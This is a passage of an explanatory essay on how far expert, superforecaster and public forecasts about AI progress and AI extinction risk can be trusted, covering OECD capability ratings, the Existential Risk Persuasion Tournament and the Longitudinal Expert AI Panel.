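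Before the event, familiarity had no significant relation to people's estimates. Afterwards, those who had known more gave lower estimates, with a correlation of −0.25. Field found a correlation of about the same size in the opposite direction, with more familiar people being more worried.

Self-selection could explain why the audience showed no relation at first. In a hypothetical town, 20% of 1,000 newcomers to the subject are worried about AI, compared with 50% of 1,000 well-informed people. Worried newcomers are more likely to attend a talk with such an alarming title, so 8% of them come, compared with 2% of unworried newcomers. That makes 16 of each. Well-informed people attend out of professional interest whatever they think, so 10% of the worried and 10% of the unworried come, or 50 of each. Half of the newcomers in the hall are therefore worried, and so are half of the well-informed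 people, so the audience shows no relation between knowledge and concern even though there is a strong one in the town.

The starting estimates are therefore weak evidence of how the general public or AI researchers see the risk. AI Impacts' respondents gave a median of 5% in 2023, but they were a different group, answered more than two years earlier, and were not asked to assume that companies would proceed unimpeded.

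The changes are better evidence because they compare people with themselves, but there was no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree. About 180 people attended, and 40 of those who answered the first poll did not answer the second. If unpersuaded people were more likely to leave early or ignore the second poll, the average change is too high. Kestin and Soares also asked about prior familiarity only after the event, when the discussion might have changed how much people thought they had known.

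With those cautions, newcomers' estimates seem to depend heavily on what they have heard recently. About an hour of discussion raised their average by 12 points, and they also became more confident. Nobody checked whether the change lasted. An AI researcher who has barely thought about extinction might be swayed just as easily, in which case a survey would partly measure the effect of that month's news.

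### Judging what AI can already do

We can check experts' judgments about what AI systems do now, unlike their estimates of extinction risk. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, asked computer scientists whether AI could pass tests designed for people. The OECD's *Assessing AI capabilities with education tests* (2023) describes three such exercises.

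The first two used the Survey of Adult Skills, an international test of reading and practical mathematics. In 2016, 11 experts met for two days and answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" for each question. In 2021, another panel of 11 rated the questions online, from 0% (AI cannot do it) to 100% (AI can do it), and then discussed the results in a four-hour meeting. They were asked to imagine a team that had a year and up to $1 million to adapt existing AI techniques to the test. The 2021 ratings for the mathematics questions diverged widely, so in 2022 the OECD asked four specialists in AI and mathematical reasoning to rate those questions.

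The combined results for 2021 and 2022 appear in the OECD's *Experts' assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy* and the OECD's *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education*:

| | Literacy | Numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 11 | 15 |
| Questions | 57 | 56 |
| Share AI could answer, by majority vote | 80% | 66% |
| Average size of the majority | 78% | 62% |
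| Questions with a two-thirds majority | 48 | 18 |
| "Maybe" and "don't know" answers | 20% | 12% |

On literacy, the experts mostly agreed, and their estimate had risen from 55% in 2016, which fits the progress of language models in those years. On numeracy, five experts gave average ratings between 0% and 20%, while four gave averages between 80% and 100%. A single vote often decided whether a question was counted as one AI could answer. The majority figure was also lower than in 2016. This would mean that AI had become worse at mathematics in five years, which the OECD calls implausible.

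The experts expressed less doubt about numeracy than about literacy, even though they disagreed much more about numeracy. If they were all answering the same question, many of them must have been badly overconfident.

The experts interpreted the question differently. One item showed a salesperson's mileage log and asked how much the company owed for a trip. Some experts gave high ratings because they thought engineers could train a system to solve it, given enough similar tables. Others gave low ratings because they doubted that one system could handle this item and all the charts, maps and texts in the rest of the test. In discussion, both groups agreed that narrow systems could pass and that a machine with general mathematical ability did not yet exist.

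The four specialists received clearer instructions and more examples, and said they understood the task, but their ratings still ranged from very low to mostly positive. This time they disagreed because they had different dates in mind. Three of them thought a year's work would probably succeed. The lowest rater judged systems as they stood that day, but agreed that AI would probably be able to pass within a year.

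Gaps in knowledge also mattered. Baret, Révai and colleagues, who describe the project's methods, point out that a language specialist may not know the latest results in computer vision, and many questions required knowledge of both fields. Experts tended to rely on the published test results they happened to know, and nobody can follow the thousands that exist. Discussion let them share what they knew, but none changed their ratings when the organisers invited them to after the meeting, so the published figures do not include what they had learned.

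### Ratings compared with a real system

The ratings from the third exercise, in 2022, could be checked against a real system. Twelve of the earlier experts and 33 new ones rated 20 science questions from the Programme for International Student Assessment, a test for 15-year-olds. Researchers later gave 16 of these questions to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model released before the experts gave their ratings, and it solved 12 of them.

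The experts' average rating was above 50% for 11 of the 12 questions that GPT-3.5 solved, and for two of the four that it failed. If an average above 50% counts as a "yes", the experts were right about 13 of the 16. The OECD concludes that experts can correctly assess the current state of AI. That is generous, because someone who answered "yes" every time would have been right about 12. However, the experts' average ratings for the three questions they got wrong were 47%, 55% and 62%, all fairly close to 50%, so they had at least expressed doubt about those questions.

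GPT-3.5 was also an imperfect standard. The experts had to judge what developers could build with existing techniques, so a question GPT-3.5 failed might still have been solvable with those techniques. Its successes are more informative because it had no special preparation. The experts' average confidence was 61%, while GPT-3.5 solved 75% of the questions it was given, which suggests the experts were slightly too cautious.

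Their ratings also went out of date quickly. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills* reports that GPT-3.5 scored 66% on a wider set of science questions from the same programme, and GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, scored 84%. An expert who was right about AI in 2022 could be wrong a few months later because the systems had improved.

Adding more experts did not solve these problems. The 33 new participants, 15 of whom were graduate students, gave ratings similar to those of the original panel. To recruit them, the organisers had contacted 189 people and offered some of those people €800.

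The OECD has since turned to direct measures of AI, such as benchmark results, partly because the experts kept citing them to justify their ratings. It still needs people to choose and interpret the measures, and to judge abilities that nobody has tested. No such results exist for human-level AI or extinction, so the organisers of those forecasts still have to decide whose judgement to use.

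## Specialists and superforecasters on existential risk

People who know a field well have often forecast it badly. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected the best-known evidence in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over nearly two decades, he asked 284 professional commentators and advisers on politics and economics to forecast events in many countries. Most questions had three possible answers, such as that a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. The experts gave a probability for each answer, about 82,000 probabilities in all.

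On average, the experts were about as accurate as someone who gave each answer a one-in-three chance. About 15% of the events they called impossible happened, and about a quarter of the events they called certain did not. Simple rules, such as assuming that the latest trend would continue, did better. Specialists forecasting their own subject were no more accurate than experts on other subjects, though both groups beat undergraduates who had read a short briefing.

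### When experience produces good judgement

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about experts' intuition, agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable signs of what will happen next, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Experienced firefighters meet both conditions, because fires behave in regular ways and a firefighter soon sees whether a judgement was right, but people who forecast politics years ahead do not.

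Forecasting AI test scores a year ahead partly meets both conditions. Scores have tended to rise as developers use more computing power, and forecasters find out within months who was right. People forecasting the date of human-level AI have no earlier cases to learn from and will see only one outcome. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to learn from a mistaken forecast. AI researchers do get regular feedback on their own experiments, but that trains them to judge which experiments will work.

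Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, so a forecaster who reasons from a well-tested model could be accurate without meeting them. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that nobody has such a model for AI catastrophe.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala directly compared predictions by experts and non-experts in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). They examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the earliest from the 1950s. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The experts' predictions followed much the same pattern as those of non-experts and as predictions that had already failed.

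This comparison is weaker evidence against experts than Tetlock's because it covers the dates people gave, not how accurate those dates were. Non-experts may also have taken their dates from experts, which would make the two groups look alike even if the experts knew more. And people who publish a date for human-level AI are probably not typical of their field.

### How the tournament worked

Tetlock later found that some people forecast much better than others. He and his colleagues called the best performers in tournaments that an American intelligence research agency funded from 2011 "superforecasters". These forecasters had earned the name mostly on questions about politics and economics that had answers within a year or two.

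In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, brought superforecasters and specialists together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Williams (2023) reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The superforecasters came through Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company. The experts worked on subjects such as AI, biology and nuclear weapons, or on existential risk in general. The institute found the experts by advertising and by contacting university departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk.

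The tournament ran from June to October and had 59 questions, many of which asked about several dates. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes its four stages:

1. Participants made forecasts alone.
2. They discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could then change their answers.
3. Each team of superforecasters joined a team of experts for another discussion, and everyone could revise again.
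4. The teams saw what other teams had predicted and argued, and made their final forecasts.

The institute offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and for written reasons that helped other people forecast better. It could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so it used reciprocal scoring for questions about dates after 2030. Participants gave their own probabilities and predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The people whose predictions came closest to the groups' actual answers got the best scores.

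Reciprocal scoring grades participants on how well they predict a careful group's answer, in the hope that they will look for the evidence that group would find convincing. Their own probabilities do not affect the score. If a participant thinks the risk of some disaster is 10% but expects the superforecasters to say 1%, she can predict 1% and score well if they do, whether or not her own 10% is sensible. If the whole group makes the same mistake, participants score well by predicting the mistaken answer. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI risk?*, says that reciprocal scores do seem to go with accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether this extends to distant ones.

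### An eightfold difference

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. These are the median probabilities that Hadshar reports for AI causing each of them, from about 30 AI specialists and 88 superforecasters:

| Event | By | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
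| Catastrophe | 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| | 2050 | 5% | 0.73% |
| | 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| | 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| | 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

The AI specialists thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. For extinction by 2030 the ratio was 200, although both groups thought it extremely unlikely.

Specialists outside AI were also more worried about risks from their own fields than the superforecasters were. The nuclear experts' median for extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 was 0.55%, compared with 0.074% for the superforecasters. For natural and engineered diseases, the medians were 1.01% and 0.012%, though only seven biology experts answered. Specialists and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI in percentage points, but the ratio between their medians was about the same for AI as for nuclear weapons,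 and much larger for disease. Their disagreement therefore seems to come from something more general than their views on AI.

Choosing one group's forecasts over the other's can change a decision. Clancy tried to work out whether speeding up science does more good than harm, given that it may also help people make dangerous viruses. The tournament's specialists implied an annual risk of extinction about 140 times as high as the superforecasters did. In Clancy's model, the specialists' figures can make faster science a bad idea for someone who values the distant future, while the superforecasters' figures make it a good idea unless that future is worth an enormous amount.

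Other decisions depend less on which group is right. When Hadshar's colleagues asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when they divided $50 billion in a hypothetical world that was spending nothing on any of these risks.

### Four months of argument

The discussions hardly narrowed the gap. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) also report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views.

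This is odd if each side respected the other's judgement. Someone who says 3% and learns that an equally capable person has studied the same question and says 0.4% should normally move some of the way towards that estimate, unless there is reason to think the other person made a mistake.

The format may have made persuasion difficult. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement complained of slow written exchanges with mostly anonymous teammates. One recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply and forgetting the details by then. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the discussion was spread too thinly over the 59 questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) quotes McCluskey's account at length.

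The Forecasting Research Institute tested this explanation in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024), with a smaller group that discussed only AI. The 22 participants disagreed strongly and worked together on the question, many of them for 50 hours or more. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. By the end, each side could largely explain the other's arguments, but their views had barely moved closer. A lack of time and attention is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement.

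These 22 people also looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would change their minds. They expected the best one to close the gap by only about one percentage point. Yet both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically valuable mental work by 2100. The worried group put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next 1,000 years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Very bad outcomes included some short of extinction, such as the death of half of humanity. Much of the disagreement was about how soon powerful AI would do great harm.

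### Were the experts unusually worried?

The experts were probably more inclined than most specialists to take these risks seriously, since the institute recruited some of them through organisations that work on existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many members of that movement worry about AI. A commenter on the institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Experts who cared less about the subject may have been more likely to leave. For much the same reason, Williams warns against treating the biology experts as representative of their field.

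Selection probably explains part of the gap, but AI Impacts' surveys suggest that it doesn't explain all of it. The AI researchers surveyed had not volunteered for a tournament on existential risk, yet their median answer of 5% was closer to the AI specialists' 3% in the tournament than to the superforecasters' answer. The 5% and 3% figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers outcomes besides extinction and has no deadline, while the second is for extinction by 2100.

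The superforecasters were a selected group too. They had qualified by doing well on short-range questions, where dramatic changes are rare and forecasters who expect little change are usually right. That expectation would make their forecasts less accurate if AI did bring a dramatic change.

### Base rates and the general level of danger

A common explanation for the gap is that superforecasters give more weight to base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened. Because AI has never caused a catastrophe, a forecaster who starts from base rates will begin with a very low probability. Sceptics in the tournament also noted that the internet had raised economic growth less than people expected, and that researchers had been promising human-level AI for decades.

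The questions about natural disease allow a test, because a historical record exists. Williams reports that teams most often estimated a 0.3% to 0.35% chance per year of a disease that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years. Over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, the lower figure implies a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.003)^78

or about 21%. The final medians that Clancy gives for natural diseases were 8.14% for the experts and 3.62% for the superforecasters. Both groups went far below the historical rate, presumably because medicine has improved, but the superforecasters moved further away from it. Loyalty to base rates can't explain that.

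The institute found that people who gave high probabilities for AI also tended to give high ones for disease and nuclear war. This may be because people differ in how fragile they think the world is, with those who expect governments and scientists to deal with most dangers giving lower figures for all three. The correlation could also arise if some people write larger numbers than others when they mean "unlikely".

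### Did the specialists know more about AI?

Most of the superforecasters were not AI specialists, and they had less evidence in 2022 because the tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. McCluskey found that many of them suspected recent progress in AI was hype, and he could not get them to look closely at it. Field found that AI researchers who know little about AI safety also tend to be less concerned.

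But the experts did not necessarily know much about AI either. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts he met, though he saw only a small part of the tournament. When the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, most did not want to change their forecasts. Evidently, they either had not been missing information about AI's abilities or did not think the new information was relevant to the risk.

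In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. The survey defined this as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the economy as much. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% under this assumption, and the AI specialists' rose from 2% to 6%. The specialists' median was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and six times after it, so most of the gap was about how dangerous such AI would be rather than how fast AI would progress.

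Karger and colleagues suggest another explanation, that participants looked for evidence that supported what they already believed, and did so more freely on distant questions, where they would not soon be proved wrong. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. These people also overestimated how worried other participants were.

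The first finding also has an innocent explanation. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it surpasses people, and that this is decades away, should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The second finding is harder to explain away, because it shows a mistake about something the institute could check.

That mistake also affects how to read the reciprocal scores. In both groups, the people with the best scores gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of the AI specialists gave a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI specialists. But the top fifth was only five people. Also, a worried person who assumes that others are worried too will get a poor score even if the worry is justified. The superforecasters' advantage in reciprocal scoring came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, many of whom had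 discussed forecasts with each other for years.

### The first accuracy results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 separate questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published that September, reported that both specialists and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress.

Three of the questions were about scores on benchmarks. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts. A fourth question asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential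 risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

Neither group did well, since both thought every one of these outcomes less likely than not, but the experts gave each one a higher probability than the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios of the two groups' probabilities would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But the same general improvement in language models contributed to all four, and if they count as a single piece of evidence, they favour the experts by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

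The superforecasters also underestimated spending. Their median forecast for the cost of the largest AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, and by 2023 a leaked estimate for GPT-4 was already $63 million.

The experts made larger errors than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but only AI moved quickly. Their better AI forecasts may therefore reflect a general optimism about technology as well as knowledge of AI.

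The two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was small (0.18 standard deviations) and not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the third percentile of the tournament's participants.

As in Tetlock's early study, simple rules, such as assuming no change or extending the current trend, did better than individual people. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, much more than the difference between experts and superforecasters. The median was still no more accurate than extending the trend.

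### Does short-range accuracy identify the right group?

Accuracy on the tournament's early questions has not so far shown whose distant forecasts to trust, though the organisers had hoped it would. When they divided participants into four groups by accuracy, the most accurate group was neither more nor less worried about the long-run risks than the least accurate. The correlations between accuracy and concern were all close to zero.

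This result does not show that the two skills are unrelated. The institute compared accuracy with people's beliefs about risk, because nobody knows which of those beliefs are correct. With only 38 questions, luck also affects each person's score, which would hide a weak relationship.

More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will agree by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. According to the online magazine Big Think, it will take 10 to 20 years to begin comparing people's short-range and long-range accuracy. Specialists on a panel that the institute started in 2025 have also underestimated progress on an AI benchmark.

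The extinction forecasts may never be settled. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62% chance of surviving to 2100, and the specialists gave it 97%. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.03, so survival would be almost no evidence for the superforecasters' estimate over the specialists'.

### Asking for "1 in X"

Both groups' figures may also depend on how the organisers asked the question. As part of the same project, Karger and colleagues surveyed college graduates about the risk of extinction. Some gave a percentage, as usual. Others first saw examples of rare events with their odds, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". This second set of graduates gave estimates that were lower by a factor of almost a million.

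Percentages may have pushed the first group's answers up, because people mostly see percentages between 1 and 99 and may treat 1% as the smallest reasonable answer. The second format may have pushed answers down, because the lightning example may have acted as a very low anchor. Neither format is neutral, so the experiment can't show which answers were closer to the truth, or even to what people believed. It does show that many of these graduates had no stable probability in mind.

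The respondents were members of the public, and the institute did not run the same comparison on the tournament's specialists or superforecasters. An institute employee, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team but expected it to be smaller in the tournament, because most experts already had a view on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that a smaller effect could still be huge. If the format changed the specialists' answers by a factor of only 1,000, their 3% would become 0.003%.

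The tournament's own answers give some reason to doubt an effect of that size. The superforecasters, answering in percentages, gave a median of 0.0001%, or one in a million, for extinction from AI by 2030, so they were evidently willing to write very small numbers. The specialists' median for the same date was 0.02%, so they did not treat 1% as a minimum either. There could still be a smaller effect on the figures for 2100.

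AI Impacts called the effect "extreme and surprising" and knew of no other experiment that had found it. One result from one sample is not enough to justify correcting other surveys, but it concerns the same kind of number that those surveys publish.

A replication would also need to separate the effect of the answer format from that of the examples, since both changed. Another commenter suggested showing some people tiny percentages, such as the chance of dying from lightning, and others everyday odds, such as the 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five. The format would be responsible if the first group still gave high estimates and the second still gave low ones, and the examples would be responsible if the pattern reversed. Running the test on AI researchers as well as the public would show whether a published median of 5% could have been a tiny fraction of 1% if the question had used a different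 answer format.

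## A monthly panel of AI experts, scored against events

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. The institute asks the same people questions about AI every month and plans to do so for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys of 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. Many of the questions concern the next year or two, so the institute can score some forecasts while the panel is still running. So far AI has mostly progressed faster than all three groups expected. The experts have usually been more accurate than the public, but they have been more accurate than the superforecasters only on some questions.

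### How the institute chose its experts

The organisers wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. They listed highly cited computer scientists, people who had written top-rated conference papers, leading economists, staff of AI companies, and researchers at institutions that work on AI policy. They also invited people TIME magazine had named among the most influential in AI, and let invitees recommend others. The 339 people who joined were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy experts.

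Of the 4,013 people on the organisers' lists, 280 (about 7%) completed at least one survey. The other 59 experts presumably came through recommendations. Compared with the group the organisers first set out to recruit, those who joined were more likely to have ties to effective altruism (about 28% versus 14%) and less likely to work at a leading AI lab (8% versus 18%).

Murphy and colleagues correct for such differences by giving some people's answers more weight, as opinion pollsters do. Answers from people at leading labs count about twice as much as they otherwise would. The weighting hardly changed the results, but it can correct only for characteristics the organisers recorded. If the lab employees who joined think differently from their colleagues who didn't, giving their answers more weight makes the error worse.

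Each survey has five or six questions. Experts receive about $167 per completed survey, superforecasters $83 and members of the public $8. The superforecasters spent a median of 90 minutes on each survey, about twice as long as the experts, and wrote longer explanations. The number of experts who completed a survey fell by 23% between the first month and the second, but by only 4% between the second and the third.

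### From three quantiles to a pooled forecast

For an event that either happens or doesn't, panelists give a probability. For a quantity, they usually give three quantiles, at 25%, 50% and 75%. They see past figures where these exist, and they write down their reasons. The institute awards prizes for accuracy with proper scoring rules. The standard rule of this kind for a quantile charges different prices for being too low and too high. If the forecast is *x*, the outcome is *y* and the quantile's probability is *q*, the penalty is

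*q* × (*y* − *x*) if the outcome is above the forecast

(1 − *q*) × (*x* − *y*) if the outcome is below it

For the 75% quantile, the penalty is 0.75 for each point the forecast is too low and 0.25 for each point it is too high. A forecaster therefore minimizes her expected penalty by reporting her actual 75% quantile, the value she thinks the outcome is three times as likely to fall below as above.

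The institute's headline figures are usually the median of the experts' medians. For example, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030. A quarter of the experts gave 9% or less and a quarter gave 30% or more. Individual experts were also unsure, with quantiles that typically ran from 9% to 28%.

To show both kinds of variation together, Murphy and colleagues fit a curve to each expert's three numbers and average the curves. The variance of the averaged curve has two parts:

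total variance = average variance of the experts' own curves + variance of the experts' means

Suppose one expert expects 10% and another expects 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each expert's own variance is 100. Their means lie 10 points on either side of 20, which adds another 100, so uncertainty and disagreement each contribute half of the total. Across all such questions in the real panel, experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation and disagreement between them for 51%. Someone who consults a single expert will therefore miss about half of the variation, even if that expert is frank about how little they know.

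Knowing an expert's profession hardly helps to predict which side of a disagreement they will be on. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts, and few were statistically significant. Yet within the panel as a whole, a quarter of the experts gave AI more than an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040, and another quarter gave it less than 30%. (OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution arrived 14 years before that deadline.)

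### An expected share of votes is not a probability

One question in the first survey described three scenarios for the end of 2030: slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. The organisers asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. On average, the experts answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. Murphy and colleagues at first reported these figures as probabilities, writing that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

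Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that the panelists had forecast a share of votes rather than a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote, for example, may give that candidate a 90% chance of winning the election.

The expected share depends on how likely an expert thinks rapid progress is, and also on how the expert thinks the panel will vote. If *p* is the probability of rapid progress, *a* is the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it happened, and *b* is the share that would choose it anyway if it did not, then

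expected share = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

Four imaginary experts can have very different views about AI and all arrive at 23%:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it does not | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0% | 100% | 23% | 23% |
| Expert B | 10% | 86% | 16% | 23% |
| Expert C | 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| Expert D | 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

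Expert A is sure that rapid progress will not happen but thinks that some colleagues are easily impressed. Expert D thinks rapid progress is quite likely but expects half the panel to deny it. Only Expert C's answer equals the probability, because Expert C trusts the whole panel to vote correctly.

Even Expert C might not have answered 23%. C thinks the share will be either 100% or 0%, with 0% more likely, so C could reasonably have written 0% if the question seemed to ask for a best guess. Some panelists probably did the calculation, some probably gave their most likely result, and others may have overlooked the wording and stated their own probability of rapid progress, but nobody can now tell which did which.

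The organisers had good reason to ask about votes, since people will probably still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote gives the institute something definite to score. One of the report's co-authors defended the design on these grounds in reply to Bouchard. But by December 2, 2025 the institute had changed the text, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording describes the answers correctly but doesn't give the probability that most readers wanted. The organisers could have come close to it by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel would choose "rapid".

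Bouchard also objected to the choice of scenarios, because even the slow one includes a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Someone who expected AI to stall completely still had to count that as "slow progress". Describing so much progress as slow may have anchored people's expectations too high. The co-author replied that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Both could be right, since people disagree about what AI can do now, but then the answers mix opinions about the present with forecasts. The organisers used only one version of the question, so they can't measure how much the wording mattered.

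### The forecasts that events have overtaken

Most of the panel's forecasts can't be scored yet, but events have already overtaken several. Four of these concern tests of AI systems. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that might take a doctoral student several days. LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of programming problems, and the panel forecast scores on its hard section. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. ForecastBench compares AI systems' forecasts with those of superforecasters.

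These are median forecasts and the outcomes so far, from the institute's reports and from Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025 and reviewed its record in October 2026:

| Forecast | Median answers | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro (hard) score in 2026 | Experts 14% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
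| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Work that AI assists at the end of 2025 | About 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annual rate of revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI will beat superforecasters on ForecastBench | Superforecasters 2028, experts 2030, public 2033 | Roughly level by July 2026 |

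The experts' clearest miss was on FrontierMath. Only 23% of them gave a median forecast of a score of at least 90% by the end of 2030, and AI reached that score more than four years before then. Their forecasts were still much closer than the public's.

Experts made their LiveCodeBench Pro forecasts between November 20 and December 20, 2025. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, which was their median forecast for 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. But a reader of its report pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The previous best models had solved one each, but three between them. On a test this short, a model that could solve 20% of such problems in the long run would still solve five or more about one time in six. The panel was also forecasting the best score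 by any model, which luck tends to inflate when many models are tested.

The time-horizon forecast was better. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. On May 8, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. This was higher than the public's forecast for the end of the year and just below the forecasts of the other two groups. Todd had forecast 6 hours, and by October thought that was about right.

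The panel's low forecasts for AI use at work are weak evidence that panelists underestimated the speed of progress. Murphy and colleagues had shown them a starting figure of 2% of work hours, from an early version of another team's paper. A later version put it between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Panelists who saw 2% and forecast about 4% expected AI use to double. If the outcome of 5.7% is comparable with the revised starting figure, AI use grew by about 40%. The forecasts may have been too low because the starting figure was too low, even though panelists expected faster growth than took place.

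### Which group came closest?

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd estimates that what the leaders predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18. An especially aggressive scenario called *AI 2027* also did well, with events moving at about 70% to 90% of the pace it described. Its revenue figure was even too low. In the scenario, the largest AI company earned at an annual rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's actual rate was about $65 billion.

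The evidence is fairly consistent that experts beat the public, but mixed on whether they beat superforecasters. Murphy and colleagues found that in 2025 the two groups mostly agreed, though superforecasters expected slightly less progress. In 2026, however, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts on METR's time horizon and on ForecastBench.

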